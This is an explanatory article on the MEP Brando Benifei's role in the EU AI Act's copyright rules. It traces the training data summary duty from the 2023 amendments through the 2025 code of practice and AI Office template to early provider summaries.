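# Brando Benifei on copyright and training data transparency in the EU AI Act

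## Benifei's role and the copyright rules in the AI Act

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament from the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D). He was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. A few lines in its 113 articles require companies that build large AI models to have a policy for respecting copyright and to publish a summary of the material they trained on.

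As co-rapporteur for the AI Act, Benifei helped steer the text through Parliament and negotiate it with the national governments in the Council. Two committees shared responsibility for the Act. EU Agenda lists Benifei as rapporteur for Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, as rapporteur for Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. On 13 March 2024 Parliament approved the deal they had reached with the Council.

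Since October 2024 Benifei has also co-chaired Parliament's Working Group on the Implementation and Enforcement of the AI Act with the Irish Renew member Michael McNamara, as Kroet reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* (2024). The group also includes members of the Legal Affairs Committee, which deals with copyright. Earlier that October, Euronews (2024) had reported that the committee was asking for a place in the group, which was originally meant for the other two committees. The working group can ask questions and apply pressure, but the European Commission has the power to enforce the rules on AI models, which it does through its AI Office.

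### Copying, the mining exception and the opt-out

A language model learns from examples. Typically a crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) downloads text and images, and the developer stores them, removes duplicates and unusable material, converts the rest into a uniform format and feeds it to the model. Most of these steps copy the work. Copyright gives authors and publishers the exclusive right to reproduce their works, so the copying matters legally even if nobody reads the copies. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, finds that scraping, preparation and training "often entail copyright relevant reproductions". Recital 105 of the AI Act (European Commission edition) sets out the general rule that any use of protected content needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies.

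The copyright exception relevant to commercial developers is Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790*. It allows copying for text and data mining (TDM), which is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and correlations. Some lawyers dispute that the exception covers training generative models, but the AI Act is written on the assumption that it does.

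Article 4 allows a developer with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining without permission or payment, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Lawful access normally includes pages that anyone can open in a browser and databases to which the developer subscribes. Anyone can rely on this exception, for commercial or non-commercial purposes.

The permission does not apply if the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving the right to mine the work. For material on the open web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable so that a crawler can detect it. Recital 18 of the Directive mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as places to put it. A publisher might also add an instruction to robots.txt, the file crawlers check before reading a site, or use a purpose-built signal such as the TDM Reservation Protocol. For other material, a contract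 or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

Ignoring a valid opt-out takes the developer outside the exception. Recital 105 draws the consequence that providers, the companies or bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, "need to obtain an authorisation from rightsholders" before mining the work. Without one, and with no other exception to rely on, the copying is ordinary infringement. The rightsholder can sue in a national court, and Quintais thinks injunctions are the remedy developers in Europe have most reason to fear, since a court might conceivably order an infringing model off the market. (How anyone would remove one book's influence from a finished model is a separate problem, and the techniques for it were immature when he wrote.)

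The opt-out has one large gap, which is that it doesn't apply to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mining for scientific research. They have their own exception in Article 3 of the Directive. In September 2024, in a case brought by a photographer, a Hamburg court applied the German version of that exception to LAION, a non-profit that assembles image datasets, some of whose data commercial companies have used for training.

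Quintais also finds the Directive unclear on whether an opt-out applies to a work or only to a particular digital copy of it, when the opt-out must be in place, and what "machine-readable" requires. The Hamburg court remarked in passing that a reservation in ordinary prose in a site's terms would meet that requirement. Quintais disagrees, and he regards most of the public opt-out declarations by collecting societies and record companies as political signals with little legal effect.

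A novelist's publisher might make the opening chapters of a novel free to read on its website, with a machine-readable reservation of rights. A crawler's operator would then need a licence to collect those chapters. But someone else might have uploaded the whole novel to a file-sharing site without the reservation, and a different crawler might collect it from there.

The opt-out covers the pirated file if it attaches to the work, but probably not if it attaches to the copy. The novelist may not need to win that argument, because Article 4 covers only "lawfully accessible works", and the case for counting a pirated upload as one is weak. That case has some support in recital 14 of the Directive, which was written with researchers in mind and counts "content that is freely available online" as lawfully accessed, without requiring that the rightsholder put it there.

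The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) companies reduces the problem a little. Signatories to its copyright chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), agree not to circumvent paywalls or crawl sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. This commitment does not cover pirate sites that no court or authority has dealt with. A company could also get the novel from a dataset that another organisation scraped. That organisation has no copyright duties under the AI Act unless it provides a model itself.

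However the law treats each route, the novelist has a more basic problem, because the copying took place on a company's servers and left no trace that an outsider could see.

### The two duties in Article 53

The AI Act's copyright rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. The European Commission's text of *Article 53*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, contains two relevant duties.

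Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". In particular, they must identify and honour opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", using a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two obligations.

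How much the first duty demands is less clear than it looks. A duty to have a policy is not obviously a duty to succeed. Quintais reads it as at most an obligation to make an effort, possibly only an obligation to have the document, though he thinks the bare-document reading would sit badly with the Act's recitals. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them for interpretation, but they cannot create duties by themselves.)

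Under recital 106 of the AI Act, a provider that sells in the EU should have a compliant copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the European market by training somewhere with laxer copyright rules.

Quintais doubts that a recital can do this, because copyright is territorial. If a company copies the novel onto servers in the United States, American law decides whether the copying was lawful, and releasing the finished model in Europe does not make that copying an infringement under European law. At most the company has breached the AI Act, and Quintais finds it odd to penalise a provider for disregarding EU copyright law where that law did not apply. Other scholars disagree. Eleonora Rosati, for example, argues that copying essential to a model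 for the EU market is closely enough connected to the EU for its law to govern. Quintais has the stronger case on copyright. The rule makes sense, however, as a condition for selling a product in Europe, since importers of toys and machinery must meet European standards wherever the goods are made. The Commission might then act over the American copying, but the novelist probably could not win an infringement judgment in Europe.

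Recital 107, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets out the compromise over the training data summary. The summary should help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to exercise and enforce their rights. It should also take account of trade secrets, and so be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, it could list the main datasets, such as large databases or archives, and describe the other sources in narrative form.

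These aims conflict. A rightsholder wants to know whether one particular book was used, and a list of the main datasets may not tell them. Developers reply that the composition of their training data is a trade secret. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* sets this objection against outsiders' need to know the datasets, sources and processing steps before they can use their rights. An itemised list also faces a practical objection. Copyright arises without registration, the threshold of originality is low, ownership can differ from country to country and ownership data are poor. Quintais concludes that a duty to list every protected work with its owner would be impossible to meet. That is a good argument against a complete register of works and owners, but a much weaker one against naming the websites a crawler visited, which the developer can record during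 the crawl.

Under Recital 108, the AI Office should check whether providers have fulfilled both duties "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data". The recital also says that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright law, which therefore remains with rightsholders and the courts.

The two duties therefore depend on each other. In the policy, the provider promises to honour opt-outs, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing something about the model's training data. Quintais says a summary could help establish three things: whether the copying had a link to EU territory, whether the provider had lawful access to the sources, and whether an opt-out was in place at a given source when it was crawled. If the summary names the publisher's site and the period of the crawl, the novelist's publisher can compare that period with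 the date of its reservation. If the summary mentions only "publicly available web data", the publisher learns nothing it can use. In either case, the summary does not reveal the pirated copy unless it names the file-sharing site.

Conversely, a summary that reveals the use of the novel is of limited value unless the provider had some obligation not to use it. The code of practice, in the wording at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes its copyright commitments as "complementary" to the duty to publish a summary.

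Quintais expects that a provider that satisfies the AI Office on both duties will probably benefit from a presumption that it also met the lawful-access and opt-out conditions of the Copyright Directive. If the Office accepts a summary with little detail, the novelist could therefore be worse off in court than if the Office had made no decision.

These rules do not give rightsholders a right to payment. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but no part of the fine goes to authors or publishers. Rightsholders also cannot sue for breach of the AI Act itself; Quintais finds only a right to lodge a complaint. Under recital 17 of the Copyright Directive, member states should not provide compensation for uses under the directive's text and data mining exceptions, on the grounds that the harm would be minimal, although that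 reasoning refers only to scientific research. An author can opt out and then charge for a licence. OpenAI has signed licensing agreements with the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and Axel Springer, among others, but such deals depend on bargaining power, which individual novelists mostly lack.

### When the duties apply

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, so for the first year a provider could break the rules without risking a fine. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

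The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act without changing any of these dates or the wording of Article 53(1)(c) and (d). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Commission's powers began. The delays described in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, concern the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. The amended articles keep the 2025 and 2027 dates for general-purpose models, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that enforcement starts in August 2026. Benifei did not lead on this amendment; Parliament's rapporteurs were McNamara and the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of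 simplifying AI Act* (2026).

The date of a model's release therefore matters to the novelist. In December 2026, a model released in the spring of 2025 may still have no summary, and its provider would not yet be breaking any rule.

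## How the training data summary entered the law, 2023 to 2024

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no copyright duty. It regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing, and had no chapter on general-purpose systems. The national governments agreed on their version in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament was still drafting its own version, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT's release.

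### A late amendment

On 17 April 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed requiring companies with generative AI systems to disclose any copyrighted material used to train them, ThePrint reported, citing four people who had been at the meetings. Some committee members had first proposed banning the use of copyrighted material to train generative models, but gave this up in favour of transparency, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The committees agreed on disclosure within about two weeks, which was probably easier because disclosure, unlike a ban, did not contradict the text and data mining exception in the Copyright Directive.

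A draft that leaked at the end of April 2023 required providers of generative models to document and publish "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Quintais objected to this wording in May, arguing that nobody could list every protected work and its owner.

The word "protected" is hard to apply because it describes a work's legal status, which a crawler can't determine from the page. Suppose a crawler saves a recipe blog. The list of ingredients is probably free to use, but the blogger's photographs and personal stories are probably protected. The readers' comments might be protected, depending on how original a court finds them, and a poem quoted at the bottom could be out of copyright in one country and still protected in another. A company with billions of such pages would have to guess or treat everything as protected, which would make the word redundant.

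Quintais also complained that lawmakers had added the duty at the last minute without assessing its impact. He suggested requiring providers to make a good-faith or best effort to document how they deal with copyrighted data, and argued that rightsholders could not use their opt-outs without access to the datasets themselves. In *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), the law firm Freshfields similarly described the draft's disclosure obligations as not very clear, though far-reaching.

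The two lead committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. European authors' societies welcomed the vote the same day in GESAC's *AI Act* (2023). The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and negotiations with the Council opened that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

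Parliament's version put the duty in Article 28b(4)(c) and required a "sufficiently detailed" summary. The *Wall Street Journal* had already seen those words in a draft, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could be forced to show its sources*. The phrase ruled out a one-line notice but didn't specify how much detail was enough. The duty applied to providers of foundation models (Parliament's term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) used to generate text, images, audio or video, and to companies that turned a foundation model into a generative system. A neighbouring clause required safeguards against generating content that breaks EU law, which Quintais read as covering output that infringes copyright.

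### What Benifei wanted from disclosure

Benifei gave his clearest explanation in *Plénière au Parlement* (L'Hostis, 2023), a Euradio radio interview dated 17 June. He said Parliament wanted information about protected training material to be public so that authors who felt that someone had infringed the copyright rules could "ask for compensation".

That argument is about enforcing rights that authors already had, which helps explain why the Act did not rewrite copyright law. Parliament's clause applied "without prejudice" to EU and national copyright legislation, so the Copyright Directive, then four years old, still governed what a developer may copy. The new duty was only meant to let authors find out what developers had copied.

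However, disclosure alone would not have secured compensation. The June wording did not guarantee enough detail for an author to recognise a copied work, and the mining exception could still have made the copying lawful.

Benifei did not mention copyright in his opening or closing speech in the debate of 13 June, according to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). He presented the new chapter on systems like ChatGPT as a way to obtain transparency and to reduce the risks of discrimination and illegal content, and he spent more time on watermarks for AI-generated material and on facial recognition. Tudorache did raise copyright, telling MEPs that the text included transparency "regarding copyrighted material used in their training". In the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) Group's statement *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves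 the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, Benifei called ChatGPT "a wake-up call", and the group took credit for extending the Act to such systems.

Speakers also meant different things by "transparency". Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said in the same debate that Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on the need for transparency in generative AI, by which he meant a digital mark on the images, videos and texts that AI produces. That agreement did not obviously extend to the data used to train a model.

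Benifei was nonetheless fairly optimistic about the governments. He told L'Hostis that they had not dealt with the question because they finished their text in December 2022, before generative AI became so important in the debate. He said many of them supported Parliament's approach, but he could not rule out "a strong lobbying by various interests" that might change their attitude.

### Creators ask for more, companies for less

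Some of those the duty was meant to help thought it was too weak. In *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, the Federation of European Publishers called Parliament's text a positive first step but warned that a mere "detailed summary" would not let rightsholders protect their rights.

The most detailed criticism came from the European Guild for Artificial Intelligence Regulation (EGAIR), a network that grew out of an Italian association of comics professionals. By its own count, it brought together more than 100,000 creatives, along with publishers and unions. EGAIR said it had proposed the amendment that became Parliament's disclosure duty. In October 2023, however, it told a committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies that a summary could not be effective because the company could decide what to include (*L’AI ACT e l’importanza della tutela delle opere, delle professioni*,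 2023).

EGAIR wanted a public register of every protected work in the training data. Artists could search it by name, web address or image, and each audio file would come with a three-second sample. EGAIR considered a list of links inadequate because around 20% of the links in the most popular datasets had stopped working since their creation. The network also wanted developers to obtain explicit consent before training and to pay in proportion to the revenue from exploiting the works.

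EGAIR also distrusted the opt-out. An illustrator who draws a book cover has no control over the metadata when a foreign publisher or a private seller uploads the picture to Amazon. Some companies let artists opt out only after training, when, EGAIR argued, removing even one image would require retraining the model from scratch.

The objection to the opt-out is strong. The register is harder to defend because it raises the same problem of deciding what is protected, and because, if it hosted files as well as links, it would itself copy and publish works on a huge scale. EGAIR accepted that future copyright protection seemed to belong in copyright law. It still wanted to use the AI Act because European elections were due in 2024, and it expected creators to go without protection for at least three years if the Act was finalised as it stood. In his known statements from 2023, Benifei does not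 support a full register or a requirement of prior consent.

The technology industry argued that even the summary was unnecessary. *AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright Demands*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, a lobby group's policy blog, argued that EU copyright rules already protected rightsholders from unwanted use and that new requirements would harm European AI developers. The first claim overlooks the problem that disclosure was meant to solve, since rightsholders cannot check whether developers respect their opt-outs. The governments gave more weight to the second claim.

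On 16 November 2023, three weeks before the deal, Benifei spoke at a conference held by the Italian news agency ANSA in the European Parliament. *EU and AI, a historic transformation that needs regulating* (Bagnoli, 2023) reports that he hoped for unity with the 27 governments, including Italy's, on watermarking and copyright. He did not include copyright among the issues he named as divisive, which were surveillance, biometric control and predictive policing.

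Within days, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that companies would draw up themselves. *AI Act*, in the Italian AI law newsletter Legge Zero, described the attempt by some countries, including Italy, to make significant changes as one of the twists of the final weeks. The three countries' proposal did not target copyright in particular, but the training data summary was one of the binding rules and would probably have been dropped with the others.

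Benifei had already responded to this sort of proposal in the June debate. He supported voluntary commitments as a way to prepare for the law, provided nobody thought they could replace binding rules, and said that Parliament would not let large companies or governments dilute its work. In his later account of the negotiation, *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025), he wrote that the Council feared obligations on general-purpose models would penalise European developers. By his account, Parliament replied that these models had a systemic role and that obligations should be proportionate along the whole supply chain. He doesn't mention copyright there either.

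The Italian government's position alarmed the country's cultural sector. On 4 December, 34 organisations published a joint appeal, FIMI's *AI Act europeo* (2023). They included the authors' and publishers' society SIAE, the book publishers' association AIE, the newspaper publishers' federation FIEG and the film industry body ANICA. They asked the government to support Parliament's transparency rules and rejected a softer text and self-regulation.

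The appeal went further than Parliament's position. Developers would have to keep records of the sources, content and works used for training, as well as publishing information about them. The rules would cover non-commercial systems and any system whose output people used in the EU. If a developer failed to comply, the law would presume that it had used an author's work. This last demand would have mattered most in court, because authors would no longer have had to prove copying they could not observe.

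### The December 2023 deal

Parliament and Council reached an agreement in December after a negotiating session of about 36 hours. Benifei and Tudorache presented it at a joint press conference with Breton and Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, according to the European Parliament. The agreement kept the binding duty but changed its wording.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
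|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nobody | Nothing on copyright |
| Leaked draft, April 2023 | Providers of generative AI models | Publish a summary of the use of training data protected by copyright |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Providers of foundation models used for generative AI, and companies that specialise such models | Publish the same summary, now "sufficiently detailed" |
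| Final text, March 2024 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", on the AI Office's template, and have a copyright policy |

The most important change removed the reference to copyright from the summary. A provider now has to describe all its training content, whether or not copyright protects it. It can report that it crawled the recipe blog without deciding whether the comments were original enough to be protected. This answers most of Quintais's objection to the April draft. It also means a company can no longer leave out a source on the grounds that its legal status is uncertain.

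The copyright policy was another gain for Parliament. The April and June versions only gave rightsholders information that might help them use the opt-out. The final text requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs.

Parliament also gave up its clause on safeguards against unlawful output. The enacted Article 53 has no counterpart, so its copyright duties concern the material used to train a model, not the model's output. The recital on trade secrets gave companies an argument for disclosing less. The negotiators left the template to the AI Office and so avoided deciding how much detail is enough, the point on which creators and developers disagreed most.

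The Act left out the creators' larger demands. It contains no register of works, no requirement of prior consent beyond the existing opt-out, no right to payment and no presumption of use. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the Act, later complained that there had been no majority for stronger copyright protection.

While the deal awaited final approval, Benifei discussed the disclosure duty on a podcast with the lawyer Giulio Coraggio. The *New York Times* had just sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, and the two discussed the scope of the duty in light of that case, according to Coraggio's description of the episode in *The Approval of the EU AI Act and What to Expect Next*. The lawsuit was similar to what Benifei had described in June, when he spoke of a rightsholder going to court over training, but the newspaper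 was suing in the United States and had no European summary to use.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Benifei told Baccini (2024) that the regulation would bring transparency and democratic values "inside the development of artificial intelligence", a broad claim that could cover the training data summary. Two days later, in Eunews' *Benifei* (2024), he called for a directive on AI in the workplace to follow the AI Act.

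## Benifei on the code of practice and the template, 2024 to 2025

Much of the AI Act's effect on copyright would depend on the code of practice and the template for the training data summary, neither of which existed when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office wrote the template. Parliament had no vote on either document, but Benifei could comment as co-chair of its working group. His public comments were mainly about the code.

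On 12 December 2024, about a month after the first draft of the code appeared, Benifei told the internal market committee that "certain measures need to be clarified and strengthened". He gave the example of mandatory information sharing, which he wanted to help people assess a model's biases and its compliance with data protection law. The working group also wanted independent experts to assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most powerful models. Stieffatre's account in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* does not mention copyright.

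On 17 February 2025, Benifei told the committee that there were still "serious concerns" about the "transparency" of training data and its accessibility for "downstream suppliers", according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. Downstream suppliers are companies that build products on someone else's model. Under a separate part of Article 53, they receive technical documentation that the public never sees. His concern was at least partly about those companies, so it would be a stretch to read it as a defence of authors.

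### The exchange with Voss

That same month the *Guardian* reported a disagreement about copyright between Benifei and Axel Voss, who had steered the Copyright Directive through Parliament before working on the AI Act. Voss saw a legal gap in the Act. Benifei called it "a very strong text" that could shift power to rightsholders. He blamed companies, which in his view were pushing for a minimal interpretation because of what the Act would cost them.

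Voss is right that the AI Act gives authors no new right over training. It relies on the opt-out they already had under the Copyright Directive. But the gap is in the Directive, and the Act's negotiators chose not to fill it.

The gap could also turn out to be smaller than Voss feared. In *Like Company*, the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice, one question is whether the mining exception covers training generative models. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*). If the Court decided that the exception does not apply, developers would need another legal basis for the copying, usually a licence, even where the author had never opted out.

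Benifei's description fits the Act's binding duties and large fines better than its summary requirement. The Act does not define how much detail is enough, and its recital on trade secrets, which Parliament had accepted, helps companies argue for a short summary.

There is good evidence that companies did argue for one. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a presentation from January 2025, summarises the replies to the office's consultation. Providers opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses or the precise composition of their data, and they wanted a broad interpretation of trade secrets. However, the presentation records their reasons as security and competitive advantage, not the cost that Benifei mentioned. Rightsholders and NGOs wanted work-by-work disclosure of all sources.

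Voss and Benifei could both be right, because Voss was talking about what authors may forbid or charge for, while Benifei was talking about what they could find out. The shift in power Benifei hoped for depended on the summaries naming enough sources for rightsholders to act, and the template was still a draft in February 2025.

### From the third draft to the final code

In March 2025 Benifei, Voss and other former negotiators of the Act signed a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They complained that the third draft of the code made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The letter is mainly about systemic risk and does not mention copyright, but it is relevant here for its general principle that a code of practice may not narrow what the legislators agreed. That principle would also protect the copyright duties, but it would not settle how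 much detail a summary needs, because the Act leaves the template to the AI Office.

Days later, major copyright holders also complained that the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to people trying to enforce their rights, Fortune (2025) reported.

Benifei criticised the third draft again when the internal market committee debated it on 28 April. According to Szczepanski (2025), in *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator’s wishes*, he feared that the Commission was making developers' obligations lighter than those in the Act and called for a substantial revision before publication. Szczepanski lists copyright among the subjects the code was supposed to address, but Benifei criticised the draft as a whole.

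The drafters were also under pressure from the other side. Kroet's *'Thank you for the copyright'* reports that Meta's policy chief said in February that the company would not sign the text as it then stood, and that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission against the code in April. It also reports that Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who heads CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, warned MEPs in May that the code ignored creators' calls for transparency.

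The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to:

- adopt and apply a copyright policy;
- copy only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web;
- follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- take proportionate technical measures against infringing output;
- give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

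For companies that sign, the commitment on output partly restores the safeguard that Parliament gave up in the December 2023 deal. The law firm Paul Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the code creates no binding obligations. Companies can also sign one chapter without the others, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

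On the day of publication, CCIA Europe, the technology industry lobby group behind the blog that had called the copyright demands pointless in 2023, said the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

On 16 July, Benifei and McNamara called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025), and "a necessary first layer of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, but thought it had still balanced industry's concerns against civil society's demands, including on transparency. They urged every provider to sign the whole code, warned against merely symbolic signatures and said the code's effect would depend on the AI Office. The fullest summary, CADE's *European Parliament working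 group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, does not mention copyright or the template.

This judgement was much milder than the one Benifei gave in April. The experts had revised the text since then, but the rules were also about to apply, and rejecting the code in mid-July would have left companies without agreed guidance.

### What the template requires

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, after receiving over 430 responses to its first consultation and comments from 111 stakeholders on its preliminary approach. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) records that the AI Office also presented the draft to the parliamentary working group that Benifei co-chairs. Benifei has made no known public comment on the final version.

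The form is six pages long. The table compares it with the draft that the AI Office presented in January. (Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text.)

| Field | Final template, July 2025 | Draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types and amount of data | Text, image, audio, video or other, with one of three size ranges for each; kinds of content; languages; latest collection date | Number of tokens or bytes, images, or minutes |
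| Public datasets | Name and link for each dataset above 3% of the public data of its type; general description of the rest | Threshold of 5%; total sizes and number of datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has commercial licences, and for which types of data | Also the total size for each type |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Identification of those above 5%; total sizes |
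| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; months of collection; kinds of site; top 10% of domains by size of content | Top 10% of domains for each type of data; total sizes |
| User and synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on users' data, and from which services; AI models that generated training data | Also total sizes |
| Opt-outs | Whether the provider signed the code; measures to respect opt-outs before and during collection | Also measures to remove opted-out works after collection |
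| Illegal content | General description of measures to avoid or remove it | Content the provider considers unwanted, and measures against it |

Most of the changes reduced the amount of detail. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have 10,000 times as much training text as another. Open Future, which had proposed a blueprint for the template, objected to these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, though it recognised its own categories of data sources in the final version. The threshold for naming public datasets did become stricter, falling from 5% to 3%.

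### A publisher below the threshold

Suppose a large AI company trains on text scraped from 2 million domains. In its summary, it must list the top 10%, which means the 200,000 domains that supplied the most content. A small poetry publisher's site has 300 short pages and ranks 900,000th. The summary will leave out the publisher's domain and about 1.8 million others, even though the company may have trained on every poem.

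Small and medium-sized AI companies have to list even fewer domains, either the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. A start-up that scraped the same 2 million domains would have to list only 1,000 of them, or 0.05%. The 5% limit applies only to companies that scraped fewer than 20,000 domains.

It is also unclear how to rank the domains. The template requires a list that is "representative" across types of data, but gives no formula. Ranking by file size alone would push text publishers down the list, because video files are far larger than text files. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the requirement soon after the template came out.

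If the summary names the crawler and the months of collection, the publisher can look for that crawler in its own server logs. A match would prove that the crawler visited the site, but not that the company trained on the poems. The publisher can also ask the company directly. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain, but providers do not have to answer. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the publisher would still have to prove in court that the company used its content and infringed its rights.

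The domain list doesn't cover ready-made datasets. If the company got the poems from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, it has to name the archive but not the sites in it. The publisher could search the archive if it knew which release the company had used.

Companies can leave smaller datasets unnamed. For example, a downloadable collection of 200,000 pirated books with 100,000 tokens each would contain 20 billion tokens. If a company used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the collection would be 0.2% of that, below the 3% threshold, and a general description would be enough.

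### Trade secrets and the creators' reaction

In January the AI Office had said it aimed to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The Commission explains in its notice that it applied this by requiring specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. Licensed data need little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. Providers must give more detail about public datasets because that information is already public, but they can keep the names of private datasets confidential unless they are publicly known. They never have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The Commission considers that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires.

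This is fairly persuasive for licences, although an author whose publisher signed the contract may know nothing about it. It is weaker for scraped websites. The notice presents the list of top domains as a balance with trade secrets, but does not explain why the list stops at the top 10%. The largest sources probably reveal the most to a competitor, and the company has to publish those, so secrecy is a poor reason for leaving out the poetry publisher. Keeping the summary short is a better reason, but the template allows providers to supply the list as a downloadable file, so length should not be a great obstacle.

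When Parliament approved the Act, creators asked for a template that would make it possible to enforce copyright and for a formal role in drafting it, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). On 30 July 2025, in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the code, the accompanying guidelines and the template as "a missed opportunity". They said the Commission had largely ignored the people the rules were meant to protect. They also rejected "any claim that the Code of Practice strikes a fair and workable balance", which was close to what Benifei and McNamara had claimed two weeks earlier.

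The signatories asked Parliament and the national governments to challenge the process. One of them, the journalists' federation, objected in particular to the 10% limit and said companies could avoid their obligations by invoking trade secrets (European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*). The claim about trade secrets goes too far, because the template limits disclosure field by field and contains no general exemption that a company can claim.

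### What providers have published

In the first few months, the largest companies published almost nothing that followed the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began to apply, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both companies gave only very brief descriptions of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

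The researchers checked up to 242 points in each document and gave one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. The Swiss model Apertus received an A and an A+, and Microsoft's Phi-4 a D and an F. Under the template's question about training on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not exactly how much it revealed. Bria received an A for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

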